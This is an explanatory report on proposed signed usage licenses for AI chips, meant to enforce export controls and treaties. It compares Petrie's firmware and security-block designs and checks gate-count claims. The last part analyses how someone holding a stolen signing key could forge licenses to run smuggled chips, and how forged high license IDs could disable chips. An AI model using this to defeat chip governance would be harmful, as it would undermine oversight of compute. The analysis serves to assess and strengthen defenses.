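# Forging signed usage licenses and offline license tokens for AI chips

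## What a chip usage license is and who has proposed it

A usage license for an AI chip is a small digital file that allows one particular chip to do a stated amount of computation. Suppose an American company sells AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run large AI models, to a data center abroad. Each chip arrives with an allowance of a million billion ticks of its internal clock, the figure in a sample license from Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024). At one and a half billion ticks a second, the allowance lasts a little under eight days of continuous work. When it runs out, the chip stops computing until its owner loads another license. Only the issuer, which might be a regulator, the chip's vendor or several bodies acting together, can make a license that the chip will accept. If an inspector finds that some of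 the chips have been removed from the data center, the issuer sends no more licenses for them, and they stop working within days unless the new owner has a stock of unused licenses.

Researchers call this arrangement offline licensing. It works only as long as the chip can distinguish genuine licenses from forged ones, because anyone who can forge a license that the chip accepts doesn't need the issuer.

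A usage license is a license that the chip itself reads. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from an export license, which is a government's permission to ship goods abroad. In January 2026, for example, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed case-by-case review of applications to export chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. Officials handle export licenses on paper, and the licenses have no effect on how the chip runs.

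### Keys, signatures and firmware

In most of the proposed designs, the chip verifies that a license is genuine by checking its digital signature. The issuer first generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It then runs a signing program that uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from the license. The chip runs a checking program that uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the license. Anyone can run this check, but nobody without the private key should be able to produce a signature that passes. Changing one digit of the license, for example to enlarge the allowance, makes the check fail.

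The license is the signed message. The issuer keeps the private key (the license-signing key) secret, and the chip stores the matching public key (the verification key). An owner who dissects the chip and reads out the verification key can check licenses but can't make them, unless they can compute the private key from the public one. Ordinary computers can't do this for well-chosen schemes, but a large quantum computer might be able to.

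Signing programs generally sign a hash of the message, a short value of fixed length that anyone can compute from the data. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two messages with the same hash. If someone could find two licenses with the same hash, a signature on one would also be valid for the other, which might allow more use of the chip.

A message authentication code, or MAC, does a similar job with a single secret key shared by the issuer and the chip. The issuer computes a short tag from the license and the key, and the chip repeats the computation and compares the results. MACs usually need less circuitry than signatures, but an attacker who extracts the key from the chip can forge licenses, because the key that checks tags can also make them.

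The license check also has to be somewhere the owner cannot delete it. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, and an owner who could load different firmware could load a version without the check. The usual defense is secure boot, in which the chip verifies at startup that the maker signed the firmware with its private firmware-signing key, and does not run any other firmware. Petrie reads Nvidia's public documentation as showing that the H100, a data-center chip, already has secure boot.

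### From export terms to treaties

The idea developed as a way to fix American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An export license governs only the shipment, and a chip still works if it later passes to a smuggler. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for technical mechanisms that might help, and two research organizations published proposals within ten days of each other in January 2024.

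The first proposal came from Aarne, Fist and Withers in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report uses the term "operating licenses". A security module on the chip would tie its functioning to a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much as some business software stops working when a subscription lapses. They had in mind owners found to have acquired a chip in breach of an export agreement, and users who refuse a legally required check. They wanted to start with a firmware update for chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion, and to leave the enforcement of international agreements for later. They estimated that the technical work would take 18 months to four years, with protection against physical tampering the hardest part.

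Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, a research institute that does much work for the US government, followed with an 81-page working paper. Its subtitle, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions to "exempt" chips from two export-control classifications. This suggests a bargain in which a chipmaker accepts the mechanism and gains customers. According to Ansari's summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a chip with an expired license would drop to 1% of its performance in RAND's version.

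Petrie, who credits both reports with the idea, says licensing might let makers sell to customers whom the export rules would otherwise bar. A policy playbook from rebuilding.tech, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, would instead leave existing controls in place and extend them only for less secure chips. It names offline licensing as one way to enforce limits on who uses a chip and where.

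Petrie's 2024 paper also proposed using licenses for an emergency halt. If a frontier model showed very dangerous capabilities, regulators could delay new licenses for everybody, and chips in general would use up the licenses they had. Licensing meant to counter smuggling only has to stop diverted chips, but an emergency halt has to work on law-abiding owners who would much rather keep computing. Perhaps partly for this reason, Petrie did not want chip makers to decide who gets a license, since they would have a commercial interest in never refusing one. The paper is also the most optimistic about how soon licensing could be ready. It estimates roughly three months for a proof of concept in firmware and six for a sturdier version, with deployment possible within a year, though this approach would leave the chip open to physical attack.

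A second design, proposed in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would take longer to deploy but offer better protection. Each new chip would have thousands of security blocks spread across it, small circuits that each check licenses independently and control an operation the chip needs to work. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around half a percent of an H100's transistors.

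The paper also favors a license over a shutdown command because a government can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection, while a chip that stops by default needs no signal. The license is meant to address theft, diversion and a sudden change in the known risks of AI. Petrie adds that several parties, including countries bound by an agreement, might have to approve a chip's use together.

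O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security researchers and policy specialists, describe licenses as temporary passwords. They would use licenses first for exports to countries where theft or resale is likely. They suggest that, in the longer term, the ability to enforce rules on chips could give rival states some confidence that the other side is complying, and so more reason to cooperate on safety standards. Ansari surveys other proposals that extend to treaties, including a "Global Compute Pause Button" that relies partly on offline licensing, and operating licenses that need the approval of all or most of a set of governments. Ansari expects political trouble because whoever can withhold licenses has power over every country that depends on the chips, which many states will not accept. Sharing that power among governments might ease the objection,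 but Ansari considers such joint control speculative.

The purpose of a usage license determines who would want to forge it. A reseller of smuggled servers would want a cheap method that works on a few thousand chips. A government that wants to escape a treaty could spend far more and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. Petrie lists knowledge of such weaknesses among a state attacker's abilities, but designs primarily against a secret private project with a budget of about a billion dollars.

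### Two arrangements under one name

"Offline" means the chip needs no live connection to the issuer. Someone can carry the license to the chip by hand, and Petrie suggests that owners of isolated machines could apply for licenses by email. In the literature, "offline licensing" refers to two arrangements that fail in different ways.

In one design, the issuer makes the license in advance and the chip can accept it later without further contact. This is an offline license token, and it is the main design in Petrie's 2024 paper. The chip has to record in memory which tokens it has already used, and an owner who can roll back that record can reuse the same token repeatedly. Owners can also stockpile tokens, which weakens an emergency halt.

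In the other arrangement, the chip first produces a nonce, a number used only once. The owner sends it to the issuer, who signs a license valid only for that nonce. Such a challenge-response license can't be stockpiled or reused, provided that the chip never repeats a nonce. However, if legitimate owners can't reach the issuer, they lose the use of their chips when the current allowance runs out. Petrie therefore recommends licenses that last for days, and emergency routes such as satellite links or the physical transport of storage devices.

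Petrie's 2024 paper mentions challenge-response only as a fallback for chips without secure memory, but Petrie's 2025 design uses it as the standard method. A claim that offline licensing resists a particular attack may therefore be true of only one of these arrangements.

### Prototypes and law in late 2026

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, graded 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. Ansari graded on-chip metering, which licensing needs in order to count down the allowance, and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari rated signed licenses that need periodic renewal as near-term if engineers build on the security features of existing commercial chips, but as still a research problem if the licenses must withstand a determined attacker with physical access to the chip.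 This difference may explain much of the gap between Petrie's estimate of months and CNAS's estimate of years. Getting enough of the new chips into use could take another four years, according to figures Ansari takes from CNAS.

Ansari based these grades on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The grades would not reflect an unpublished prototype inside a chip company, but they mean that no publicly documented AI chip had governance-grade licensing in April 2026, even in a laboratory. Both Ansari and O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock functions of an Intel chip, as a commercial precedent. It shows that a manufacturer can sell and administer such licenses. It is much weaker evidence about security, because a state that evades an export control gains a supercomputer, far more than the few processor features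 a customer gains by cheating Intel.

Lawmakers have so far asked for ways to find out where chips are, rather than for usage licenses. The US Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would as drafted accept facility inspections, company attestations or signals that reveal a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal background, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, any one of which would suffice if it "enables reliable verification" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A chip could meet that test and still work after being smuggled. Makers would also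 have to notify the government of suspected diversions, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On December 4, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. They had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package. Eastland's unnamed sources spoke of minimal changes, so a late requirement for usage licenses would be a surprise.

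The public argument over feasibility has likewise been about tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for government audits. None of this involves a chip that needs fresh permission to keep working. Tracking and licensing could be combined, however. Ansari describes one such proposal, "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody can verify its location.

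## How a chip checks a license before it computes

The simplest proposed check, from Petrie's 2024 design, runs in firmware. During secure boot, the chip verifies the maker's signature on the firmware and checks that the firmware's version is at least the minimum stored in permanent memory. Without the version check, an owner could load an old release with the maker's genuine signature but no license check. Once both checks succeed, the firmware looks for a license in the chip's memory.

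The license has four parts: the device ID of the chip it is for, a license ID, the number of clock cycles it allows, and the issuer's signature on the other three. Suppose the chip's device ID is 4471 and the highest license ID it has used so far is 12. The owner loads a license with device ID 4471, license ID 13 and an allowance of 10^15 cycles.

### Four tests in firmware

The device ID in the license must match the chip's own. Otherwise an owner could copy one license to thousands of chips. Petrie wants every chip to have a unique ID that is very difficult to change, and suggests that a chip without one could generate a random ID and store it in secure memory.

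The license ID must be higher than any the chip has used before, so the owner can't reuse a license file. License 13 passes. But if the owner loads license 15 first, 13 and 14 become unusable, because the chip stores only the highest number it has used, not which ones it skipped. O'Gara and colleagues summarize the design as rejecting any ID lower than the most recent one, but a chip built literally to that rule would accept its latest license repeatedly.

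The allowance must be reasonable. Petrie gives the example of a negative number as an unreasonable allowance. Software can misread a small negative number as a very large positive one, which would let the chip run almost indefinitely. Since the owner can't alter a signed license, this test presumably guards against mistakes by the issuer.

Finally, the chip uses the issuer's verification key to check that the signature matches the other three parts of the license. That key is part of the firmware, so an owner who swapped in a different key would invalidate the maker's signature on the firmware, and the chip would not start.

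Only the signature test depends on something the owner doesn't have. Petrie wants owners to have access to the device ID because they need it to request licenses. Anyone can choose a higher license ID and a sensible allowance. The other three tests limit what an owner can do with genuine licenses.

If no license passes, the chip sends an error message requesting more licenses and does no computing. If one passes, the chip writes the number 13 to permanent memory, adds 10^15 to its usage meter and starts computing. It records the license first because, if it waited until the allowance ran out, the owner could cut the power just before then, restart the chip and use the whole license again.

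The meter then falls by one with each clock cycle. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 gigahertz), the allowance lasts about 6.8 days. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. Ideally, in Petrie's design, the chip would store several licenses so that an approved owner hardly notices the switch from one to the next.

The meter's balance is erased when the chip loses power. If the chip in the example restarts after two days, the owner loses the remaining 4.8 days of the allowance. To keep the balance, the chip would need permanent memory that its own firmware can rewrite but its owner can't, because an owner with access could keep restoring an earlier, higher balance. A license ID is easier to protect because it only goes up. Issuers could reduce the loss by making each license smaller, but the chip would then need more licenses, and each one uses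 up some of its scarce secure memory.

### Counting the work and stopping it

Petrie chose clock cycles partly because they closely track how long a chip has been in use, which is simple to write rules about, and partly because every AI chip can count them. Petrie thinks the design would probably be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it only has to enable or disable a chip, whereas Nvidia's restrictions had to distinguish mining from other work.

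Because the license counts cycles rather than days, an owner who slows the clock to one gigahertz makes it last 11.6 days, but the chip still does roughly the same work. The same license would allow more computation on a newer chip, which does more work in each cycle, so an issuer that wants to limit total computation would have to set the allowance separately for each model.

Following the RAND paper, O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could count: uses of its arithmetic units, data moved to and from memory, data sent to other chips, and energy. An issuer could use some of these to target a particular kind of work. For example, traffic between chips is heavy when many chips train one model together. Ansari, also drawing on RAND, reports that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for most of these. But Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner,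 because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

An owner might also tamper with the wires that carry the count. To detect this, Petrie proposes comparing several readings, perhaps from the different clocks a chip is likely to contain. A mismatch has to carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current allowance, or the owner could keep trying. The firmware also has to compare the meter with the allowance often, and Petrie suggests tying this comparison to an operation that the chip performs constantly and that is hard to disable.

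The proposals differ on what should happen when the count reaches zero. Petrie's chip halts. O'Gara and colleagues also allow for a chip that continues at reduced capacity or loses a single ability, such as fast memory transfers. A slow mode would do less harm to a legitimate owner whose renewal is late, but a smuggler could also use it. At 1% of normal performance, as in RAND's version, 10,000 unlicensed chips could do as much work as 100 licensed ones if the task divides neatly among them.

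Petrie's 2024 paper leaves the halting mechanism to whoever builds the chip. This is a gap because even a perfect signature check is useless if the owner can disconnect it from the part that stops the chip.

### A check in every security block

The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design close this gap by putting the check and the operation it controls in the same small circuit. In the paper's simplest example, that operation is a switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the block has no allowance, the switch doesn't work, and a fault in any part of the chip would spoil the computation.

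Each block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number to use as a nonce, using a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates with slightly unpredictable timing. A controller elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and exports them, and the owner sends them to the issuer. The issuer signs a license for each nonce and sends the licenses back. The block checks that the license is for its current nonce and that the signature is valid under the verification key. If both checks pass, the block raises its allowance by a specified amount, then subtracts one for every operation it permits.

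The controller does not have to be secure. An owner who takes control of it can corrupt the nonces or deliver licenses to the wrong blocks, but the blocks will then reject the licenses.

Every block needs its own license, so each renewal requires many signatures. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewed twice a day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. The messages are small. A 128-bit nonce takes up 16 bytes, so a thousand blocks would send out 16 kilobytes and ten thousand would send 160. Petrie's estimate for a thousand blocks is similar, at about 10 kilobytes. Petrie still expects some owners to object, especially those with isolated data centers, because random-looking data that leaves a chip could in principle carry secrets.

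### How often a nonce would repeat

If a block produced the same nonce twice, the owner could reuse the old license. There are 2^128 possible nonces, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If the issuer has already signed N licenses, the chance that a new random nonce matches one of theirs is at most N divided by 2^128. Petrie assumes N is 36 × 10^12 and calculates a chance of about 10^-25.

This calculation contains a slip. Petrie assumes a thousand blocks per chip, a million chips, two licenses per block per day and five years of use, which multiply to 3.65 × 10^12. This is a tenth of the stated total and would make the chance about 10^-26. The published figure is right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses to estimate how many transistors are needed.

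The error makes no practical difference. The larger figure is the chance of a match for a single nonce, but an owner could get new nonces by restarting a block repeatedly. Even at an implausible million nonces a second for a year, the chance of at least one match would be around three in a trillion. A match would unlock only one block, for the length of one license.

These numbers assume that all nonces are equally likely. If an owner could bias the generator so that it produced only a few million values, repeats would come quickly. Petrie's main defense is to combine several sources of randomness, so that the result stays unpredictable if at least one of them is sound. Petrie also suggests building some blocks without a random generator. Such a block would form its nonce from a permanent block ID and a license counter, stored in antifuses, which are tiny elements that a high voltage permanently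 changes. Two thousand antifuse bits would cover daily licenses for five years. But the high voltage comes from outside the block, and Petrie acknowledges that an attacker might be able to disable it. The counter would then stop advancing, and the nonces would repeat.

### Whether a signature check fits in 9,000 gates

Most of the circuitry in a block checks signatures. Petrie proposes the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which works with points on a mathematical curve. The private key is a number d, and the verification key is the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed public point. Calculating Q from d is easy, but calculating d from Q is infeasible for ordinary computers.

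To sign a message whose hash is h, the issuer picks a fresh secret number k and takes r from the horizontal coordinate of the point kG. It then computes s = (h + rd)/k, with arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed prime. The signature is the pair (r, s). The block has neither d nor k, but it can compute (h/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q = dG, this sum equals ((h + rd)/s)G, which is kG for a genuine signature. The block therefore accepts the license if the horizontal coordinate of the sum gives r.

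Signing with ECDSA takes one point multiplication, and checking a signature takes two. The difference matters for Petrie's estimate of under 40,000 transistors per block, which relies on a claim that ECDSA fits in fewer than 9,000 logic gates, at four transistors per gate. Ansari repeats the claim and describes the 9,000 gates as a circuit for checking signatures.

The source Petrie cites is Wenger and Hutter (2011), in *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*. Its abstract gives 8,958 gates for a processor that multiplies a point on a curve with 163-bit numbers. That is the main ingredient of ECDSA, and the figure covers neither making a signature nor checking one. The same two engineers reported complete signature circuits that year. As Wenger and Hutter (2011), in *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations*,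 found, going from one multiplication to a full signature check adds several thousand gates:

| Type of curve | One point multiplication | Making a signature | Checking a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime field, 192 bits | 11,579 gates | 14,644 gates | 15,747 gates |
| Binary field, 191 bits | 9,301 gates | 15,293 gates | 16,618 gates |

At Petrie's figure of four transistors per gate, the checking circuits need 63,000 to 66,500 transistors, more than the 40,000 Petrie allows for the whole block. Ten thousand copies of these circuits would use about 0.8% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, compared with 0.5% for ten thousand of Petrie's 40,000-transistor blocks.

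A real design would probably be even larger. Longer numbers make a good curve harder to break, and designers today usually choose about 256 bits. Wenger and Hutter also used SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers published a collision in 2017. But even if a modern circuit were twice the size of theirs, 10,000 blocks would take up less than 2% of the chip. Petrie's cost argument therefore still holds, although the 9,000-gate figure doesn't support it.

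Speed isn't a problem either. The circuits are small partly because they are slow, taking 0.9 to 1.4 million clock cycles per check. At a modest 100 megahertz, a check takes 9 to 14 milliseconds, and the block has to do one perhaps twice a day.

### Where the two designs differ

| | Firmware design (2024) | Security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the verification key | In the firmware, under the maker's signature | In the fixed circuitry of every block |
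| Protection against reuse | The license ID must be higher than any used before | The license is valid for one nonce only |
| Link between license and chip | Device ID | The nonce, which comes from one block |
| What the chip must record permanently | Highest license ID used and minimum firmware version | Nothing, if the nonces are random |
| What the meter counts | Clock cycles of the whole chip | Operations of each block |
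| After a restart | The chip loads another stored license | Every block needs a new license from the issuer |

Where the verification key is stored determines who can change it. In the firmware design, the chip maker can replace the key by releasing an update. This is convenient if the issuer needs a new key, but it makes the license check only as trustworthy as the maker's control of its firmware. In the 2025 design, factories build the key into the circuit as mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the chip's physical pattern. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into antifuses after manufacture, when someone could load the wrong key by accident or on purpose, but nobody can replace a mask ROM key in a finished chip.

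The firmware design also depends on memory that the owner can't alter. Petrie infers that the H100 has some, because the chip must store the minimum firmware version somewhere. A security block with random nonces needs to store its current nonce and allowance only while the power is on. Cutting the power erases both, so it doesn't help the owner.

The 2025 design makes restarts harder for honest owners. After a power cut, a data center with security blocks has to collect new nonces from every chip and wait for the issuer to sign them, whereas one with stored offline license tokens can restart its chips at once. Petrie's proposal to make licenses last for days helps if the connection to the issuer fails while the chips stay on, but it doesn't help after a power cut, which resets each chip's allowance to zero.

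In theory, the blocks protect against tampering much better than a single check in firmware. Defeating the firmware check unlocks the chip, but an owner who defeats one block still faces thousands more. Ansari considers this redundancy the design's strength. He says its weakness is that the blocks are exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single tamper-proof enclosure around them.

### Intel's licenses for processor features

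Intel offered On Demand, the commercial precedent for chip licensing, on two generations of its Xeon server processors. According to TechSpot, buyers could unlock functions such as accelerators for moving and analyzing data, and Software Guard Extensions, a security feature.

The Linux kernel's *sysfs-driver-intel_sdsi* (2022), the documentation for this hardware's Linux driver, describes two files. The owner's software writes the first, an Authentication Key Certificate, to the processor's non-volatile memory. The second, a Capability Activation Payload, switches on the purchased functions. The processor uses the certificate to authenticate the payload, much as Petrie's chips use a verification key to authenticate a license. An owner who could install their own certificate could approve their own payloads, so the processor presumably has a built-in way to authenticate the certificate too.

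The arrangement works on one processor at a time. The Linux kernel provides a separate set of files for each processor socket, and software reads information from the processor in that socket to set it up. But keeping the certificate in a particular processor doesn't by itself stop an owner from copying a payload to another one. To prevent copying, the payload would also have to contain something unique to the processor, such as the device ID in Petrie's license.

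Intel seems to have given up on the product. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public code repository on November 10, 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature and that Intel has removed its web pages about it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* also reports the discontinuation. All of this coverage traces back to the news site Phoronix, which noticed the archived repository. HotHardware suspects that Intel dropped the scheme because it was unpopular. Customers who disliked paying to unlock an accelerator would probably dislike a chip that stops altogether even more.

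## What a forger of licenses gains, and what stays locked

Someone who steals the license-signing key, or finds a way to compute it, can forge licenses with valid signatures. In Petrie's firmware design, a forged license must still pass the other three tests, but the forger can satisfy all of them.

The forger copies the chip's device ID into the license and sets the license ID one higher than the last one used. Petrie included the tests of these two IDs to stop owners from sharing or reusing genuine licenses, which someone who can sign new ones has no reason to do.

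Petrie says the allowance must be reasonable but sets no upper limit. If the chip stores the allowance as an ordinary signed 64-bit number, the largest possible value is about 9 × 10^18 clock cycles, or 170 years at 1.7 gigahertz. One forged license would then keep a chip running until somebody switched it off. With a cap of 10^15 cycles, the forger would need a new license every 6.8 days, but the cap would not limit how many licenses they could forge.

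The chip's memory might limit how many licenses a forger can use. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in eFuses, memory elements that a chip can set but never clear, and guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each license uses up one eFuse, a chip with 100 spare ones can only ever accept 100 licenses, genuine or forged. At 6.8 days each, those would last less than two years. Honest owners face the same limit, so to give them five years of use, the issuer would have to raise the allowance to about 18 days per license, which would also give a forger five years.

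In Petrie's 2025 design, a forger has no device ID or license ID to fill in. The forger signs whatever nonces the security blocks produce.

### Ten thousand diverted chips

Petrie wants the 2025 design to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Suppose a smuggler has exactly 10,000 chips that use the firmware design, with licenses that each last 10^15 cycles. Without forged licenses, the chips would stop within 6.8 days unless they came with unused licenses. To keep them running, the smuggler would have to send the issuer false applications, which could give inspectors device IDs and a claimed location to check.

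Each chip needs about 54 forged licenses a year, so the smuggler needs about 540,000 for 10,000 chips. That is roughly one a minute, which one computer could easily produce. Petrie's figures imply that an issuer of security-block licenses can sign 23,000 a second, and at that rate a year's supply would take 23 seconds. If each license is about 100 bytes long, the files would total 54 megabytes. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Licensing all of them would take less than one forged license a second.

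Security blocks would require the forger to produce more signatures. With a thousand blocks on each chip and two renewals a day, 10,000 chips would need 20 million signatures a day, or about 230 a second, which one server could still handle.

The extra running time is enough to train a substantial model. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the smuggler's software achieves 40% of that, the 10,000 chips do about 2.4 × 10^24 operations before their first licenses run out. The EU's AI Act, as Ansari explains, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The smuggler would pass that threshold after about a month on forged licenses, but would still be well short of the frontier. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses.

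A smuggler could instead try to rewire the chips' circuits with a focused ion beam, which removes and deposits material at microscopic scale. Petrie argues that thousands of security blocks would require thousands of precise edits per chip, that the most common machines can't resolve features as fine as those on the newest chips, and that each edit risks damaging nearby logic. Even with only a thousand blocks per chip and one edit per block, 10,000 chips would need ten million edits. If we assume an hour per edit, a single machine would need more than 1,100 years of continuous work.

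The firmware design is easier to attack physically, but the attacker still has to attack each chip individually. Petrie expects such attacks to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

If an attack costs F to develop and c to apply to each chip, unlocking n chips costs F + nc. Most of the cost of physical tampering is likely to be in c, whereas c is almost zero for a forger who has the license-signing key. If getting the key cost $50 million, the cost per chip would be $5,000 for 10,000 chips and about $110 for 450,000. Not every kind of forgery would be so easy to repeat. A flaw that took a day of heavy computation to exploit for each signature would be of little use to someone who needs one a minute.

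Many chips share one verification key, so a forger who steals the matching signing key can license all of them with little effort per chip. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, so that a thief with one signing key can unlock only one batch. If the maker divided a million chips evenly among 100 keys, a stolen key might work on about 1% of the chips a smuggler bought through many middlemen. But the factory builds the verification key into the circuit of a security block, so each new key would probably require changes to the templates used to print the chips, and a maker may not want hundreds of keys. Separate keys also help less if the issuer stores all the signing keys in the same place.

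### Keys the forger doesn't have

A usage license permits a chip to compute, and the power to forge one doesn't extend to everything else that cryptography protects on the chip. The proposed designs use at least three kinds of private key:

| Private key | Who or what holds it | What the key signs | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| License-signing key | The issuer | Usage licenses | License any chip that has the matching verification key |
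| Firmware-signing key | The chip maker | Firmware | Make a chip run altered firmware |
| Device key | One chip | Reports about that chip | Impersonate that chip |

Without the firmware-signing key, the forger can't change the chip's firmware, so any limit that the firmware enforces by itself remains. For example, if the firmware restricts how many other chips a chip can connect to, a forged license doesn't lift that restriction.

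Forged licenses do get around limits that an issuer enforces by withholding real ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an issuer could tie license renewal to other goals, such as having chips report their activity or location. An owner with forged licenses can keep computing without reporting anything.

Such an owner can refuse to report, but can't easily send a false report. In device attestation, a chip signs a report about itself, including details such as its firmware version, with its device key. The maker keeps a list of the matching public keys. Location checks also depend on the device key. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, verifies the chip's signature on the response, and estimates the distance from the delay. The owner of a chip that has moved might fake its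 location by extracting its device key and loading it onto another chip in the approved place. The license-signing key doesn't help with this, and each extracted device key covers only one chip.

A forger also cannot give a chip a new identity. The forger writes the license to match the chip's device ID, which does not change. If the chip is on a list of stolen hardware, anyone who reads its ID can still recognize it.

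Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, need separate protection. A forged license lets a chip's owner run any model they already have, but it doesn't contain a key to decrypt anyone else's. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adding model locking, in which chips encrypt weights during training and an oversight body controls the decryption keys. A forger could train a model on such chips but couldn't take it elsewhere without a key. Model locking wouldn't stop a developer from misusing a model internally, as the paper acknowledges, so a forger with enough chips could still do harm.

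These separations help only if a thief can't take several keys at once. The *Security* documentation for The Update Framework, a system that protects software updates, recommends trusting each party only for the files it is supposed to provide. If the manufacturer renewed licenses, as the CNAS proposal allows, one company would hold both the license-signing key and the firmware-signing key. Petrie's 2024 arrangement avoids this because the regulator signs the licenses and the manufacturer only distributes them.

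### How a forged license could disable a chip

A forger could also use a license to stop a chip from working. Petrie doesn't discuss this attack; it is an inference from the published rule that each license ID must exceed the highest one used. Suppose a chip has used license 12, and someone loads a forged license with the ID one billion that allows only one clock cycle. The chip accepts the license, records one billion as its highest ID and stops almost immediately. It then rejects genuine licenses 13, 14 and so on.

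If the issuer learned what had happened, it could rescue the chip by signing a license numbered one billion and one. This wouldn't work if the attacker had used the largest number the chip can store, because there would be no higher ID. The Update Framework describes an equivalent attack on software updates, called a fast-forward attack, in which the attacker raises a version number so far that genuine updates look out of date. If the number is at its maximum, the system may never accept an update again.

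The attacker needs access to the victim's chips, or to the computer that loads their licenses, so this attack would suit a saboteur inside a data center, or a state that had hacked into one, better than a smuggler. Security blocks with random nonces are immune to it because they have no license ID to raise.

In the firmware design, the chip could prevent the attack by limiting how far the ID can jump. If it accepted only IDs up to ten above its current highest ID, it would reject the license numbered one billion, and an honest owner could still lose a few licenses without harm. A forger could keep raising the ID by ten, but would need almost 2 × 10^18 licenses to reach the end of a 64-bit counter. Until then, the issuer could sign a license with a higher number.

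This works less well if the chip counts with eFuses. A forger could use up 100 of them with ten licenses, and the chip can't reset them. The chip would then need another safeguard, such as a minimum time between licenses.

### What the issuer could notice

A forged license has a valid signature, so checking the signature does not reveal the forgery. To detect forgeries, the issuer has to record every license it signs and look for chips running on licenses that aren't in that record.

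Attestation could provide evidence of forgery for chips whose owners still deal with the issuer. Petrie suggests that regulators could prevent stockpiling by sending an owner more licenses only after attestation that the earlier ones have been used. The same reports would expose a careless forger. If the issuer has signed licenses only up to number 13 and the chip reports using number 20, someone else signed at least one license.

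A more careful owner would discard the genuine license 14 and load a forged license 14 with a larger allowance, so the chip's highest ID would still match the issuer's records. The issuer could catch this only if the chip also reported its total computation or a hash of each license it accepted. Petrie doesn't specify how detailed the reports should be.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an arrangement that would give a foreign inspectorate a similar record. A country bound by an agreement would approve licenses itself, but only on a small set of chips known to the inspectorate, which would monitor all communication with them. The inspectorate could see every approval but couldn't block any. A license forged on another machine wouldn't appear among those approvals, so to detect it the inspectorate would have to compare the number of approvals with the number of chips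 actually running.

A smuggler, however, has no reason to report anything. Unless licenses can be forged, the issuer can assume that a chip with no new licenses won't run for much longer, whether it is broken, in storage or in a smuggler's warehouse. With forged licenses, though, it might be running in a hidden data center.

The issuer would then have to look for the chips by other means. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a central registry of each chip's serial number, owners and declared use, with audits and surprise inspections. CNAS likewise says that on-chip mechanisms would need ownership tracking and some inspections. Such checks could reveal that 10,000 chips had disappeared from their declared site. The issuer could normally stop the missing chips by withholding licenses, but if their holder can forge licenses, someone has to find the chips to stop them.

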